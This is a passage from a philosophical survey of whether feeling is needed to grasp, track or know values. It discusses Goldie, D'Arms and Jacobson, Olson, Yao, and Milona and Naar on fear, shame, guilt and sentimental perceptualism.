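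Goldie's argument is therefore better read as an argument about how people come to understand danger. Once Irene has that understanding, she should be able to use it on a calm day at her desk. This reading makes the argument more plausible but weaker against the add-on theory. If Irene can think of danger in the new way without feeling anything, then thinking of it that way is not the same as feeling fear towards something, and Goldie has shown less than he wanted about what fear is.

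Blaiklock's main objection is to the fifth step. Before going out on the ice, Irene already knew that dangerous things merit fear and that fear feels some way or other. Now she knows how it feels. This knowledge about fear fills a gap in her thought about danger but leaves the rest of that thought unchanged. Blaiklock accepts that this improves her understanding of danger somewhat, but it is nothing like coming to see a face in the moon, where the trenches and craters all take on new roles as parts of the face.

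To support the objection, Blaiklock imagines that fear felt the way shame actually feels. Irene would then have discovered that dangerous things merit a state with that feel, and Goldie could have made the rest of his argument in the same words. So the argument does not show that the feel of fear fits danger in particular. The feel is merely "plugged in", and an add-on theorist can accept that much. Ballard makes a similar complaint about theories on which the link between feeling and value is arbitrary, but aims it at the claim that emotions are perceptions.

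Blaiklock considers another argument on Goldie's behalf. When Mary leaves her room, she gains the ability to pick out red things by looking at them. Perhaps Irene can now pick out dangerous things by fearing them. Fear might make the thinness of the ice stand out, so she does not have to go through everything she knows about ice. But Mary will seldom need her instruments again, whereas Irene will still need her theory, since people often fear harmless things and fail to fear dangerous ones. And even if fear gives Irene another way of detecting danger, it need not change her understanding of what danger is.

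The comparison with colour may mislead. Blaiklock imagines Harriet, a scientist who knows all about gold but has never seen any, even in a photograph. When someone hands her a piece, she learns what gold looks like, but this adds only a little to her understanding of what gold is. Scientists have made the element copernicium only in minute quantities that quickly decay. Nobody has ever seen it, yet the people who study it do not seem to understand it any less well. Experience matters a great deal for understanding red, but much less for some other things. Blaiklock suspects that values lie somewhere between gold and red. Mary might learn what red is just by seeing it once, but one fright would not be enough to teach anyone what danger is. They would also have to understand how things can come to harm, which Irene already did.

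The first step has a further problem. On one view, for which Blaiklock cites Tappolet, a thing is dangerous to someone if it is likely to harm her, whatever anyone feels about it. If so, a person could understand danger completely without thinking about fear. Goldie's claim would be more plausible if it were about the fearsome, since to be fearsome is plausibly just to merit fear. Blaiklock thinks the choice between danger and the fearsome makes little difference to the argument, and for Irene that may be true. But it affects how far the argument extends. An argument based on the fearsome would apply to a moral concept only if that concept were also a concept of what merits a particular emotion. The shameful seems to be such a concept, but kindness is not obviously one, because a kind act may call for gratitude, admiration or no particular emotion.

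Goldie could reply that Irene learns what fear is like and perhaps also comes to understand why danger merits it. Blaiklock thinks this is the most promising way to repair the argument, but that Goldie says too little about merit to show that it works. Irene already knew that fear is unpleasant and makes people avoid things that could harm them, and some philosophers would say this is enough to understand why dangerous things merit fear.

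### Seeing the kind thing to do

In his 2007 paper on moral judgement, "Seeing What Is the Kind Thing to Do", Goldie argues that in the right circumstances people can literally see what the kind thing to do is. Suppose a man at a party notices a new colleague standing alone near a group, smiling hard at a conversation she cannot join. He goes over and asks how her first week has been. If asked why, he might say he could see it would be kind. He did not consciously reason his way to this.

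Goldie distinguishes two senses in which a judgement can be non-inferential. It is phenomenologically non-inferential if the person has no experience of inferring it, and epistemically non-inferential if its justification does not depend on inference. He thinks that seeing the kind thing to do is non-inferential only in the phenomenological sense. The man's judgement comes to him at once, but its justification is that his colleague looks ill at ease, that she is new, and that people in her position usually like someone to talk to them. If he had no grounds for believing these things, he would not be justified in thinking that it would be kind to go over.

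Goldie therefore claims less than the word "literally" suggests. He does not claim that sensory experience justifies some moral beliefs without inference, which is how the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the standard thesis of moral perception. Väyrynen, who thinks that people move by habit from what they perceive to a moral judgement, could accept much of Goldie's account and object mainly to calling the result "seeing".

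Goldie's chapter in Solomon's collection describes a person who looks at meat crawling with maggots, feels disgust and sees the meat as disgusting. Goldie holds that the maggots justify both the feeling and the judgement, and that neither justifies the other. People often notice the feeling or the disgustingness before they notice the reasons, much as someone can see that a sculpture is graceful without being able to say what makes it so. In the same way, the colleague's discomfort could justify both the man's sympathy and his judgement that it would be kind to talk to her. His sympathy may help him to reach the judgement without justifying it.

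Here Goldie differs from Döring and Tappolet, who think that emotions can themselves justify value judgements. He allows that a bodily feeling can give someone a prima facie reason to believe that something frightening is nearby. But by "prima facie reason" he means only something that looks like a reason at first and may turn out not to be one.

He also thinks the ability to see the kind thing to do is part of virtue. Following Aristotle, he takes a virtuous person to be someone who feels the right emotions towards the right people at the right times. These emotional dispositions help people to notice what matters quickly and reliably. A guest with little sympathy might look at the colleague and see only someone smiling. Goldie expects the sympathetic guest usually to feel something when he sees what would be kind. But to explain how he sees it, it seems enough that he has the disposition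 and has learned from past sympathy where to look.

Goldie thinks that it is harder to see what is right than what is kind. The contrast between thick and thin concepts suggests why. Someone who has learned what kindness is knows roughly what to look for, such as loneliness or embarrassment and some small way of relieving it, and much of this may be visible across a room. Rightness can depend on almost anything. The man may have promised to drive a friend home ten minutes ago, or talking to his colleague may mean deserting another guest who needs him more. To judge that it would be right to go over, he has to consider things he cannot see, and sometimes weigh them against each other. People may still be able to see that an act is wrong when nothing can be said in its favour, as when children set fire to a cat. But if so, Harman's example is unusually easy, and it would be unwise to treat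 it as a model for moral judgement in general.

Emotional dispositions can also lead people astray. Goldie gives the example of Leontes in *The Winter's Tale*, who becomes jealous of his innocent wife, then finds evidence of her guilt everywhere and rejects even the word of Apollo's oracle. Goldie calls this skewing the epistemic landscape. People look for reasons to support what they already feel, and doubt the source of any evidence against it. He recommends taking special care when emotionally involved, but admits that people do not always know when they are. In another of his examples, a woman is angry with a colleague for missing an important meeting, but forgives him when she learns that he had to rush his son to hospital. Much later, she writes him a less favourable reference than he deserves, sincerely believing that her anger has gone.

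The reference shows a difficulty for judgements that people make without being aware of inferring them. A person who simply sees that an act is kind may have to look for her reasons afterwards, and if her feelings have misled her, they may also affect which reasons she finds. A well-founded judgement could therefore seem to her just like a badly founded one. Well-founded judgements may still be knowledge, but the fact that a judgement seems obvious is little evidence for it.

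### How much feeling Goldie requires

Goldie does not treat affect as necessary for tracking. Irene can sort dangerous ice from safe ice before she is afraid, and fear might make her less accurate. But Goldie stipulates that she has complete knowledge of the dangers. Nobody has comparable knowledge of kindness, and his example does not show that a person without feeling could acquire it. If he is right that sympathy helps people notice what matters, feeling may be very useful for human tracking even though some other kind of sorter could do without it.

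Goldie's view of knowledge is similar. He says that Irene knew the ice was dangerous before she felt any fear. Facts about the colleague at the party justify a moral judgement about her, and an unfeeling guest could learn those facts too. He might have to work out slowly what the sympathetic guest sees at once, and he might miss something, but if he succeeded he could know that it would be kind to talk to her. Feeling is therefore part of how a virtuous person comes to know, but it is not what justifies anyone's belief.

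Goldie requires feeling only for grasping, and even there his argument supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. Irene lacks a full grasp of danger to the extent that understanding danger involves knowing what fear is like. About kindness, Goldie says instead that being able to see the kind thing to do is part of grasping the concept "in an engaged way". This qualification leaves room for someone who understands kindness without being engaged by it, and the case of Irene does not show that such an understanding would be incomplete. Goldie is also cautious about whether emotion itself requires feeling. He puts feelings at the centre of emotional experience, but in a note to his chapter in Solomon's collection he says he does not insist that bodily feelings are necessary for emotion and is not sure whether "feelings towards" are.

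## D'Arms and Jacobson on fitting emotions and moral wrongness

Goldie's argument about Irene assumed that thinking of ice as dangerous means thinking of it as meriting fear. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson defend this assumption, along with similar claims about the funny and the shameful, in *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), but they reject the corresponding claim about moral wrongness. If they are right on both counts, a creature without emotions might be baffled by the idea of the shameful but not by the idea of wrongness.

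### Emotions as motives

D'Arms and Jacobson defend a motivational theory of emotion, although perceptual theorists often use their argument from recalcitrant emotion. They hold that an emotion is a psychological kind with its own goal and its own action tendency, which is a direct and urgent way of pursuing that goal. Olson (2023), in a review also titled *Rational Sentimentalism*, explains how this works for fear, whose goal is to avoid a threat. A frightened person may flee, freeze, or kick and shout, depending on what would serve that goal in her situation. These different reactions all count as fear because they share a goal.

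D'Arms and Jacobson apply the theory to what they call natural emotions, which they believe occur in every culture. Their provisional list is amusement, anger, contempt, disgust, envy, fear, guilt, jealousy, joy, pity, regret, shame and sorrow. Olson notes that they find it hard to say what joy and sorrow aim at, and concede that many other states people call emotions, perhaps including love, hope and awe, have no distinctive goal.

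Olson also doubts D'Arms and Jacobson's claim that the goal of anger is retaliation. Parents are often angry with their children, and it sounds perverse to say that they typically want to retaliate. D'Arms and Jacobson think that decent people may be unaware of their retaliatory motives. But this attributes to people motives they would deny having, and Olson asks whether that is any more charitable than the judgement theory, which attributes contradictory beliefs to people with phobias.

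The motivational theory also suits their wider aims. They want to explain what it is for something to be shameful by appeal to shame, which would be circular if shame were itself the judgement that something is shameful. D'Arms presses a similar point against the psychologist Richard Lazarus in an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*. Lazarus held that to feel guilt, a person must think she has transgressed a moral imperative. But if thinking of an act as a moral transgression is just thinking that it calls for guilt, this explains no more than saying that surprise involves finding something surprising. Perceptual theorists who describe fear as an experience of danger may have the same problem.

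An emotion of this kind can still appraise its object. A man who is angry with his neighbour is moved to retaliate. Retaliation makes sense only if the neighbour has done something to him, so we can interpret his anger as treating the neighbour's act as an offence. Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, describes D'Arms and Jacobson's method in three stages. They first collect evidence about what triggers an emotion, how it feels and what it moves people to do. They then draw on this evidence, and on literature and philosophy, to ask which appraisal makes the best sense of the emotion. Finally, they leave the question of which acts really are offences to ethical argument.

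How an emotion feels is part of the evidence here, but its goal and action tendency matter more. So it is unclear whether a state with the goal and action tendency of fear, but no feeling, would be fear or only something like an emotion. D'Arms includes a felt social inferiority in his description of shame, so he seems to expect a feeling. But on the motivational theory of emotions, a value can depend on an emotion without depending on affect.

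### When an emotion fits

Whether an emotion fits depends only on whether its appraisal is correct. D'Arms and Jacobson insist on separating fit from the many other considerations for or against feeling an emotion. Treating moral reasons for or against an emotion as if they showed whether it fits is what they call the moralistic fallacy. You would commit it if you concluded that a cutting joke about your friend isn't funny because a good friend would be angry about it. The joke may still be very funny. Likewise, someone cleaning a young soldier's disfiguring wound has good reason, for the soldier's sake, not to be disgusted, but that doesn't make the wound any less disgusting.

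Self-interest does not bear on fit either. D'Arms describes someone who laughs sincerely at the boss's joke at a party and realises afterwards that the joke was rather weak. The laughter was useful because it pleased the boss, but it did not make the joke any better. The table gives further examples, mostly from the interview; the consideration against fear was added for illustration.

| Emotion | What it moves a person to do | When it fits | A consideration that does not bear on fit |
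|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Avoid a threat | The thing is dangerous | Being afraid would make a climber clumsier |
| Shame | Withdraw, and hide or get rid of the trait | The trait is shameful | Other people despise the trait, and shame would help to conceal it |
| Envy | Outdo a rival or undo his advantage | The rival's advantage is bad for the person who envies him | Envy is ugly |
| Anger | Retaliate | Someone has committed an offence | It would be better to turn the other cheek |

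D'Arms and Jacobson do not think virtue is a guide to fit. A virtuous person may fail to be amused by a racist joke that is in fact funny. In a milder example, D'Arms says that after becoming a father he could no longer enjoy dark fiction and sick humour about bad things happening to innocent children. He thinks this is a good way for a parent to respond, but that it has left him partly blind to one kind of comic value. If so, a change in someone's feelings can be for the better and still make her worse at recognising a value. An unfitting emotion can also be admirable. Olson reports that D'Arms and Jacobson discuss a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. They think his guilt does not fit, since he did nothing wrong, but they admire him for feeling it.

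The distinction causes trouble for philosophers who try to define value by what people ought to favour. A boy may need his father's sincere admiration for his playing, so perhaps the father ought to admire it, but the playing may still be poor. These philosophers have to say which reasons bear on fit, and they cannot say "the ones that bear on value" because that would be circular. D'Arms and Jacobson face this problem too. They offer an account of fittingness in the book, but Olson finds that it leaves unclear what fittingness is and how anyone could know that an emotion is fitting.

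It is also unclear whether people must feel whatever is fitting. Fritz, in *Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like*, argues that fitting emotions are sometimes demanded and sometimes only permitted, and that feeling nothing can itself be fitting or unfitting. The magistrate hearing her fortieth cruelty case can therefore judge correctly that it merits anger without feeling any, though whether she ought to be angry is a separate question.

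### Values that depend on human emotions

D'Arms and Jacobson call the funny, the disgusting, the shameful and the fearsome "sentimental values". To call a trait shameful is to say that it is bad in a particular way, and they think nobody can explain which way without mentioning shame. People have these concepts because they are prone to these emotions and need to discuss when to feel them.

On this view, people can be ashamed of something that is not shameful. D'Arms imagines a teenager who is convinced that being gay is no worse than any other orientation, but who still feels deeply ashamed of being gay because his family and society condemn it. When he says it is not shameful, he means that shame would not fit, not that he or anyone else feels no shame about it. If he is right, he knows something about the shameful that conflicts with what he feels.

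Danger is a harder case because it may seem to be just the likelihood of harm. D'Arms replies that people can choke on cherries and a madman can attack anyone who goes outside, so if any chance of harm were enough, nearly everything would be dangerous. A dangerous thing has to be likely enough to cause a bad enough harm, and D'Arms thinks "enough" here means enough to merit fear. Two parents may agree on the chance of concussion from heading a football but disagree about whether heading is dangerous for children, and on his view this is a disagreement about what to fear.

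To support this, he imagines a rational alien without emotions. The alien sees the point of estimating harms and their probabilities, and it adjusts its behaviour smoothly as the estimates change. But it does not see why humans draw a line on the scale and call anything beyond it dangerous.

But the alien may be puzzled only because it can keep track of every risk at once. A creature with limited attention must decide which risks to look into, and a school has to allow heading or ban it. Both can use a threshold, whether or not anyone is afraid. D'Arms could say that a threshold chosen for these reasons would not capture our concept of danger. He would then have to show that our concept depends on fear rather than on these practical needs.

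Berker (2025), in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, challenges the more general claim that there is no response-independent account of when fear, pride and amusement fit. Such an account would state the conditions without mentioning the emotion. For pride, the conditions might be that the thing is an achievement and belongs to the proud person or someone close to her. A candidate for the funny is harder to think of. If Berker's challenge succeeds, someone without emotions could in principle learn the conditions and use them to track the fearsome. D'Arms and Jacobson could still reply that without fear nobody would see why the things that meet the conditions belong together. Fear would then matter much more for grasping the fearsome than for tracking it.

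Even if what is shameful depends on shame, it does not follow that people recognise it by feeling shame. *Moral Sentimentalism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats the view that values depend on sentiments as logically independent of the view that sentiments help to justify judgements about value. D'Arms does give feeling some part in learning about value. Someone who would shrug off a remark will not learn what it is like to be offended by it if she only imagines hearing it, because she will imagine shrugging it off. If she catches the feeling from someone who is offended, she is better able to consider whether the remark is offensive, though she still has to decide whether the feeling fits.

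D'Arms and Jacobson also need to explain why emotions that humans happen to have should give anyone reasons. They appeal to concerns that are "deep", meaning impossible to get rid of or possible only with great sacrifice, and "wide", meaning that many other commitments and tendencies support them. Humans care deeply and widely about what others do and why, and they take this to show that anger is sometimes fitting. Olson objects that hostility to outsiders also comes naturally to people but does not give them reasons. D'Arms and Jacobson accept that critical reflection can undermine some natural tendencies, but Olson asks why it could not also undermine the desire to retaliate.

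*The alchemists* (2025), a commentary on the book, makes a related complaint. It describes D'Arms and Jacobson as grounding certain values in facts about human sentiments while also treating the facts about those values as fundamental, and expresses doubt that they can do both. D'Arms and Jacobson are at least clear that these reasons apply to human beings but not to all rational agents.

### Whether ethics can stay out of it

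Yao doubts that anyone can separate fit from ethics as cleanly as D'Arms and Jacobson want to. They describe Ben, who is ashamed of his parents because they were impoverished immigrants. His friend Beth tells him that he should not be, since he cannot help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson say that this is the wrong kind of reason, because it does not bear on whether his shame is accurate. Yao thinks Beth may instead believe that people's self-esteem should depend only on what they are responsible for, and that someone with the right values would see his parents accurately and so feel no shame. Even if Beth is wrong about this, her mistake is about what is shameful, so her reason still bears on whether Ben's shame is accurate. In an earlier paper, Yao suggests that the moralistic fallacy seems so common partly because D'Arms and Jacobson read their own narrow conception of morality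 into other people's outlooks.

Yao finds the same narrowness in their remarks on the Donner party, a group of starving travellers, some of whom refused to eat human flesh or their own dogs. D'Arms and Jacobson think that those who refused were simply disgusted, and find it implausible that their reaction was moral. Yao thinks this explanation comes from their theory and is unconvincing. It is hard to see how anyone could tell, since a traveller's disgust might have come partly from thinking it a terrible thing to do to a dead companion, or might have been part of why she thought so.

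Yao next objects to the step from the evidence about an emotion to its appraisal. The evidence about anger might fit several appraisals: that someone has committed an offence, done wrong, got in the way, or gained power over the angry person. She thinks choosing among these requires an ethical view about which of them really calls for anger. The appraisal would then depend partly on ethics, so it could not give ethics an independent foundation.

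Yao also asks about emotions missing from D'Arms and Jacobson's list, such as gratitude, nostalgia, or a kind of guilt mixed with fear that perhaps only people raised in cultures shaped by Judaism and Christianity feel. D'Arms and Jacobson accuse judgement theorists of multiplying emotions by drawing fictitious distinctions. Yao replies that people have good ethical reasons to distinguish feeling guilty from feeling contrite, or feeling resentful from feeling cross, whether or not any science needs those distinctions.

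Yao's last objection is that the argument from deep and wide concerns moves from what people naturally care about to what they have reason to care about. She offers a more charitable reading of the argument, on which its conclusion is only that a moral theory should take account of what human beings can live up to. She thinks supporting that conclusion would require studying how emotions have developed in different cultures, including those that tried to suppress them. She traces all these difficulties to John McDowell's idea that nobody can grasp a concept such as "shameful" from outside the practices that give it its point. Her objection about appraisals also bears on D'Arms and Jacobson's argument about wrongness, because that argument depends on what guilt appraises.

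### Agamemnon's guilt

Moral sentimentalists explain wrongness much as D'Arms and Jacobson explain the shameful. On a simple version of the sentimentalist view, an act is wrong if and only if it would be fitting to feel guilty about it. D'Arms and Jacobson reply with the myth of Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet will succeed at Troy. They think that even if he did what he morally ought to have done, guilt is fitting because he betrayed his daughter. If so, an act can merit guilt without being wrong.

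They therefore propose a dual-aspect theory of guilt, on which guilt is an appraisal of what the person did as either a personal betrayal or a wrong, and is fitting in both cases. This rules out an easy repair to moral sentimentalism, which is to count an act as wrong if it merits guilt for some reason other than betrayal. Once guilt about betrayal is set aside, the guilt that remains is guilt about wrongs, and one needs the concept of a wrong to pick it out.

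Olson is unpersuaded and suggests that every personal betrayal is pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in that respect, even if the act is permissible or obligatory overall. Guilt can also be fitting in one respect but not overall. On this view, Agamemnon's act was wrong and merited guilt insofar as he betrayed and killed Iphigenia, but not insofar as he did so to secure the success of his fleet. The act merited guilt only in the respect in which it was wrong, so the example does not show that wrongness and fitting guilt can occur separately.

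To answer Olson, D'Arms and Jacobson need a betrayal that merits guilt but is not wrong in any respect. Perhaps a woman who truthfully testifies against her brother has betrayed him but done nothing wrong. Someone who agrees that guilt would be fitting here will find the dual-aspect theory attractive. Olson would presumably say either that she did wrong her brother in one respect, or that she did not betray him. He risks calling acts pro tanto wrong only because guilt about them seems fitting, which would make his view impossible to refute.

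Agamemnon is also an awkward example because many readers will struggle to keep supposing that he ought to have killed his daughter for the sake of a fleet. If they slip back into thinking the killing was wrong, they will find his guilt fitting for that reason, and the example will only seem to work.

A defender of the link between guilt and wrongness can also borrow what D'Arms and Jacobson say about the lorry driver. Portmore, in *Deserving to Suffer*, describes guilt as "the unpleasant experience of appreciating one's apparent culpability for having done wrong". *Guilt* likewise holds that fitting guilt characteristically requires wrongdoing, though luck can affect how strong the guilt should be. On views like these, Agamemnon's guilt could be admirable but unfitting if he did the right thing. We would think badly of a father who felt no guilt, but this would be a moral judgement about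 him, not evidence that guilt is fitting. Treating it as such evidence might commit the moralistic fallacy. D'Arms and Jacobson can reply that Agamemnon chose to kill his daughter, whereas the driver betrayed nobody. The difference is real, but it justifies treating the cases differently only if betrayal by itself makes guilt fitting, which is the point in dispute.

Moral sentimentalists could also try to save their view by dividing guilt into two emotions, one about wrongs and one about betrayals, and defining wrongness by the first. Yao's defence of fine distinctions might seem to support this, but the definition would be circular unless the two emotions differed in how they feel or what they move people to do. Otherwise, one could tell them apart only by using the concept of wrongness.

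Moral sentimentalists can also appeal to an emotion or attitude other than guilt. Mason (2023) defends an analysis on which an act is wrong if it violates standards that a person would be blameworthy for violating without a moral excuse. Agamemnon's sacrifice is not an obvious counterexample, because a person who thinks it was permissible may well think he does not deserve blame. His wife Clytemnestra has reason to be furious with him either way. Mason need not say that her fury amounts to blame for wrongdoing, but he would need to explain the difference without relying on the concept of wrongness.

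So D'Arms and Jacobson have at most shown that wrongness is not the same as meriting guilt. If they are right, then as far as this argument goes, someone who had never felt guilt could still understand what wrongness is. By contrast, on their view a person with no understanding of shame would not see what anyone meant by calling something shameful. Feeling could thus be necessary for grasping shamefulness but not wrongness, though some emotion other than guilt might still be involved in grasping wrongness. The dual-aspect theory does limit what people can learn from guilt. A person who trusts her guilt can conclude only that she has either betrayed someone or done wrong, and has to think further to find out which.

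D'Arms doubts that feelings of the right general kind are sufficient for a moral outlook. In one experiment, capuchin monkeys refused a piece of cucumber when their neighbour got a grape for the same work. D'Arms says that an animal can be angry or frustrated about missing what another one got without caring about equality, let alone justice. Fair behaviour is not sufficient either. Brian Skyrms modelled populations whose members repeatedly divide a cake, and found that many of these populations evolve towards demanding exactly half. Their members do so because it benefits them, and nobody has to think that taking more would be unjust.

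D'Arms thinks an account of justice should explain why people respond punitively to injustice but respond to breaches of mere convention in other ways, such as by withdrawing from the offender. The punitive responses presumably include anger. Anger could therefore be part of why humans have moral norms, even if wrongness does not consist in meriting an emotion.

### Learning to see by feeling

Feeling might also help to train people's moral judgement. Jacobson considers this in "Seeing by Feeling" (2005), which is about the claim, common among virtue ethicists, that virtuous people can see what to do. On the traditional account, children imitate others and form habits until they have the right feelings. These feelings make them sensitive to reasons for acting, so that they see what kindness or courage requires by feeling it.

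Virtue ethicists usually consider this an improvement on intuitionism, the view that people know basic moral truths by a kind of direct insight. McDowell complained that intuitionists claim the epistemological credentials of perception for moral insight. Sight deserves trust because we know something about how it works and when it fails, but intuitionists don't explain how moral insight works or why its results should count as knowledge. Jacobson points out that virtue ethicists also talk about perception, so they need to show that they are not doing the same thing.

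He thinks their best option is to treat virtues as skills, or forms of practical know-how. *Knowing more than we can tell* gives carpentry, sailing and musicianship as examples. A person acquires such skills through experience, and learns how to act in particular circumstances without being able to state what she knows as a set of rules. An experienced sailor can look at the water and see that she should shorten sail. We can explain this without crediting her with a special faculty, because she has sailed in many winds and learned from what happened. The man at Goldie's party may be doing something similar when he sees that it would be kind to talk to his new colleague.

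Jacobson warns that the skill model does not support the most idealised claims that virtue ethics makes about virtuous people. Good carpenters sometimes spoil a piece of wood, and a person can be good at one craft and hopeless at another. If virtues are like this, a kind person will sometimes misjudge what is kind, and may be no better than anyone else at seeing what courage requires.

Moral skill is also harder to check than most others. The sailor soon finds out whether she carried too much sail. The man at the party can see whether his colleague relaxes, but he can't always infer from this that he was kind, since people also relax when flattered. Otherwise he has to rely on other people's judgement, and most of them learned about kindness the same way he did. A community that trained its children to feel the demands of revenge could produce adults who judged at a glance when honour required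 a killing, and their confidence would not be evidence that they were right.

On the skill model, feeling plays a role in learning, but the practised judgement that follows may not require feeling. For example, a sailor who learned caution from being frightened may now reduce sail calmly.

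## Does emotion find value or respond to value already recognised?

Every emotion depends on another mental state that supplies its object, which philosophers call its cognitive base. The base may be a perception, a memory, a belief or an imagining. The sailor had to see the dark water or hear the wind before he could fear the squall, and Harman's onlooker is angry with the children because she sees them setting fire to the cat. Deonna and Teroni point out that sight has no such base, since the onlooker needs no prior awareness of the cat to see that its fur is grey.

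This creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks that people recognise value by feeling. If the onlooker's cognitive base already presents the act as wrong, she recognised the wrongness before she felt angry. If the base presents only flames, a cat and some laughing children, her anger has to add the wrongness, and it is hard to see how a response to non-evaluative facts could make her aware of an evaluative one.

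In *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, Milona and Naar discuss the problem as it affects sentimental perceptualism, the view that emotions are experiences of value and the basic source of all substantive moral knowledge, much as the senses are the basic source of knowledge about the physical world. ("Substantive" leaves out conceptual truths, such as that two acts cannot differ only in that one is wrong.) This view goes further than the perceptual theory of emotion, which allows for other sources of moral knowledge. If sentimental perceptualism is true, the onlooker cannot know that the burning is wrong unless she, or someone she learned from, has felt an emotion.

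Robert Roberts accepts that emotions draw on earlier thoughts but denies that this sets them apart from perception. A person can stare at a camouflaged rabbit and see it only after someone tells her it is there. Roberts thinks that emotions resemble this informed seeing. Milona and Naar reply that people who have learned to recognise rabbits do not usually need prompting. They also think the comparison would make emotions depend on prior thoughts about value. If those thoughts are already justified, emotion is not the basic source of moral knowledge, and if they are not, it is hard to see how an emotion based on them could justify anything.

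Milona and Naar therefore say that the base of a basic emotion need not present any value. A walker must have some awareness of a bear to fear it, but she can fear it before thinking about her reasons to avoid it. Milona and Naar still have to explain how her fear could give her knowledge of those reasons.

### How anger could reveal a wrong

Ralph Wedgwood argues that emotions lack the causal connection with value that perceptions have with their objects. In Milona and Naar's illustration, a mother arrives early at her son's school, sees other children mocking and pushing him, and gets angry. What she sees and her disposition to get angry about such things seem to explain her anger without any help from the wrongness of the children's behaviour. By contrast, when someone sees that a jar is round, its roundness helps to cause her experience, which is part of why the experience gives her knowledge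 rather than a lucky guess.

Milona and Naar reply that a similar argument would show that roundness doesn't explain anything either. The jar sends different patterns of light to the eye from different angles, and the visual system converts all of them into an experience of something round. The roundness still matters, even if we could stop the explanation at the light and the visual system, because without it light of the relevant general type would probably not have reached the eye. The mother's anger likewise depends on her seeing something of a general type rather than this exact scene, since she would have been just as angry if the children had been taunting her son for being tall. If there had been no reason to intervene, she might not have seen anything of that type.

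This reply assumes that reasons and wrongs can cause things, which Harman's comparison with the proton gave grounds to doubt. It also doesn't favour feeling over thought. If the mother had calmly judged that the children were doing wrong, her judgement could have depended in the same way on the reason to intervene.

### Seeing, remembering, hearing about and imagining the cat

Perception is the easiest base for sentimental perceptualists to deal with. Suppose instead that the onlooker remembers the burning a week later and is angry again. To explain how this anger could also justify a moral belief directly, Milona and Naar borrow a distinction from Kendall Walton. Walton argues that people really see things through photographs and television broadcasts, even delayed ones, but not through drawings. A camera works mechanically, whereas a drawing depends on the artist's beliefs about the scene.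 Milona and Naar call a state "transparent" if its object causes it in this mechanical way, and they suggest that genuine memories are transparent. Many philosophers reject Walton's view of photographs, which makes the suggestion harder to defend.

The anger of the neighbour who hears about the burning by telephone is based on a belief she got from her friend, which makes it more like a reaction to a drawing. Milona and Naar accept that her anger does not directly justify her in believing that the children did wrong, and that she has to infer this from her anger together with her belief about what happened. Robert Cowan thinks her anger can justify the moral belief directly, as long as her belief about what happened is justified. Milona and Naar object that it is unclear whether any other mental state works like this. But people learn about most of the wrongs they condemn from other people,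 so on Milona and Naar's view much everyday indignation supports moral beliefs only through inference.

Readers of Harman's book only imagine the burning cat, so there is no actual wrongness to cause their anger. Milona and Naar don't want to treat this anger as an illusion, because indignation about an imagined cruelty seems fitting. They suggest that basic emotions evolved to respond to signs of value, whether a person perceives those signs or imagines them. They also suggest that anger about an imagined act presents it as something that *would be* wrong. This would help to explain why people don't run away from a bear they only imagine.

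They think that sentimental perceptualists need all five of the following claims:

| Commitment | What it says | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed Contents | The base can involve concepts even if the evaluative part of the emotion does not | People respond emotionally both to beliefs and to perceptions |
| Proximal Analogy | A value causes an emotion through its base, much as a shape causes a visual experience through light | The base seems to explain the emotion without any help from the value |
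| Transparency Constraint | An emotion directly justifies a moral belief only if its object caused its base mechanically | Some bases are only loosely connected with the world |
| Evolutionary Tracking | Basic emotions evolved to respond to signs of value, real or imagined | Imagined acts have no actual value to cause an emotion |
| Modal Inheritance | An emotion presents something as being, having been or possibly being valuable, depending on its base | Emotions about past or imagined acts would otherwise be inaccurate |

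The third claim does not fit well with the last two. An imaginary burning cannot cause anything, so the Transparency Constraint, taken literally, prevents anger about it from directly justifying a moral belief. Milona and Naar want such anger to be as good a source of knowledge as anger about real events, so presumably they need to restrict the constraint to judgements about real events.

Milona (2023), in *Armchair Evaluative Knowledge and Sentimental Perceptualism*, now doubts Modal Inheritance. Imagining a burning does not represent what would happen if there were one, so it is unclear how anger could turn it into a representation of what would be wrong. He tentatively prefers the view that the anger involves a subtle illusion that something *is* wrong. Because people know they are only imagining, they take their anger as a sign of what would be wrong. He adds that the anger can still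 be fitting if it comes from a well-functioning disposition, whereas the more usual view is that a fitting emotion is an accurate one.

### Whether emotions need an independent check

András Szigeti and Michael Brady accept that emotions help people to recognise value, but argue that there must also be a way to recognise it without emotion. Milona (2016), in *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, answers five of their arguments, each time by asking whether a parallel argument would show that our knowledge of the physical world does not depend on perception.

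Szigeti thinks emotions are heuristics, or mental shortcuts. For example, people deciding how severely to punish a wrongdoer tend to go by how outraged they are. One of his arguments is that people often rightly overrule their emotions, as when someone in a secure harness is afraid of falling but knows she will not fall. He therefore doubts that emotion is the highest authority on value. Milona replies that people also overrule what they see, usually by relying on other things they have seen.

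He thinks that people can correct an emotion in three similar ways. They can use a principle generalised from past emotions. For example, a man strolling on a cycle path may be angry when a cyclist shouts at him to move, but then reflect that it is good to look out for other people's safety. People can also discount emotions they have in bad conditions, such as when drunk, just as they discount how food tastes after brushing their teeth. And they can trust someone else's judgement over their own.

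Szigeti also argues from harms to which many people contribute, such as pollution. Contributors often feel little or no guilt, but may still judge correctly that they are doing something very wrong. Milona compares this to knowing about protons, which nobody perceives. He suggests that emotions mostly represent what matters to the person who has them, and do not directly represent moral wrongness. People may know through emotion that suffering is bad, and combine this with a conceptual truth he borrows from Philippa Foot, that morality requires unselfish concern for human welfare.

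On this account, the onlooker's feelings would reveal only part of what is wrong with burning the cat. Foot's claim would also have to cover animals and be a conceptual truth. But an egoist who denies that he has any moral reason to help strangers does not seem to misunderstand the word "moral". If the claim is substantive rather than conceptual, sentimental perceptualists need to find an emotional source for it too, or admit that moral knowledge can have another source.

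Szigeti's third argument uses *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must choose which of her two children will live, or the Nazis will kill both. She may not be able to tell whether she feels guilt or regret, so Szigeti argues that she cannot use her feelings as evidence about what she has done. Milona compares the mother to someone looking at a large object through fog. If emotions are like perceptions, people should often have unclear feelings about difficult moral questions.

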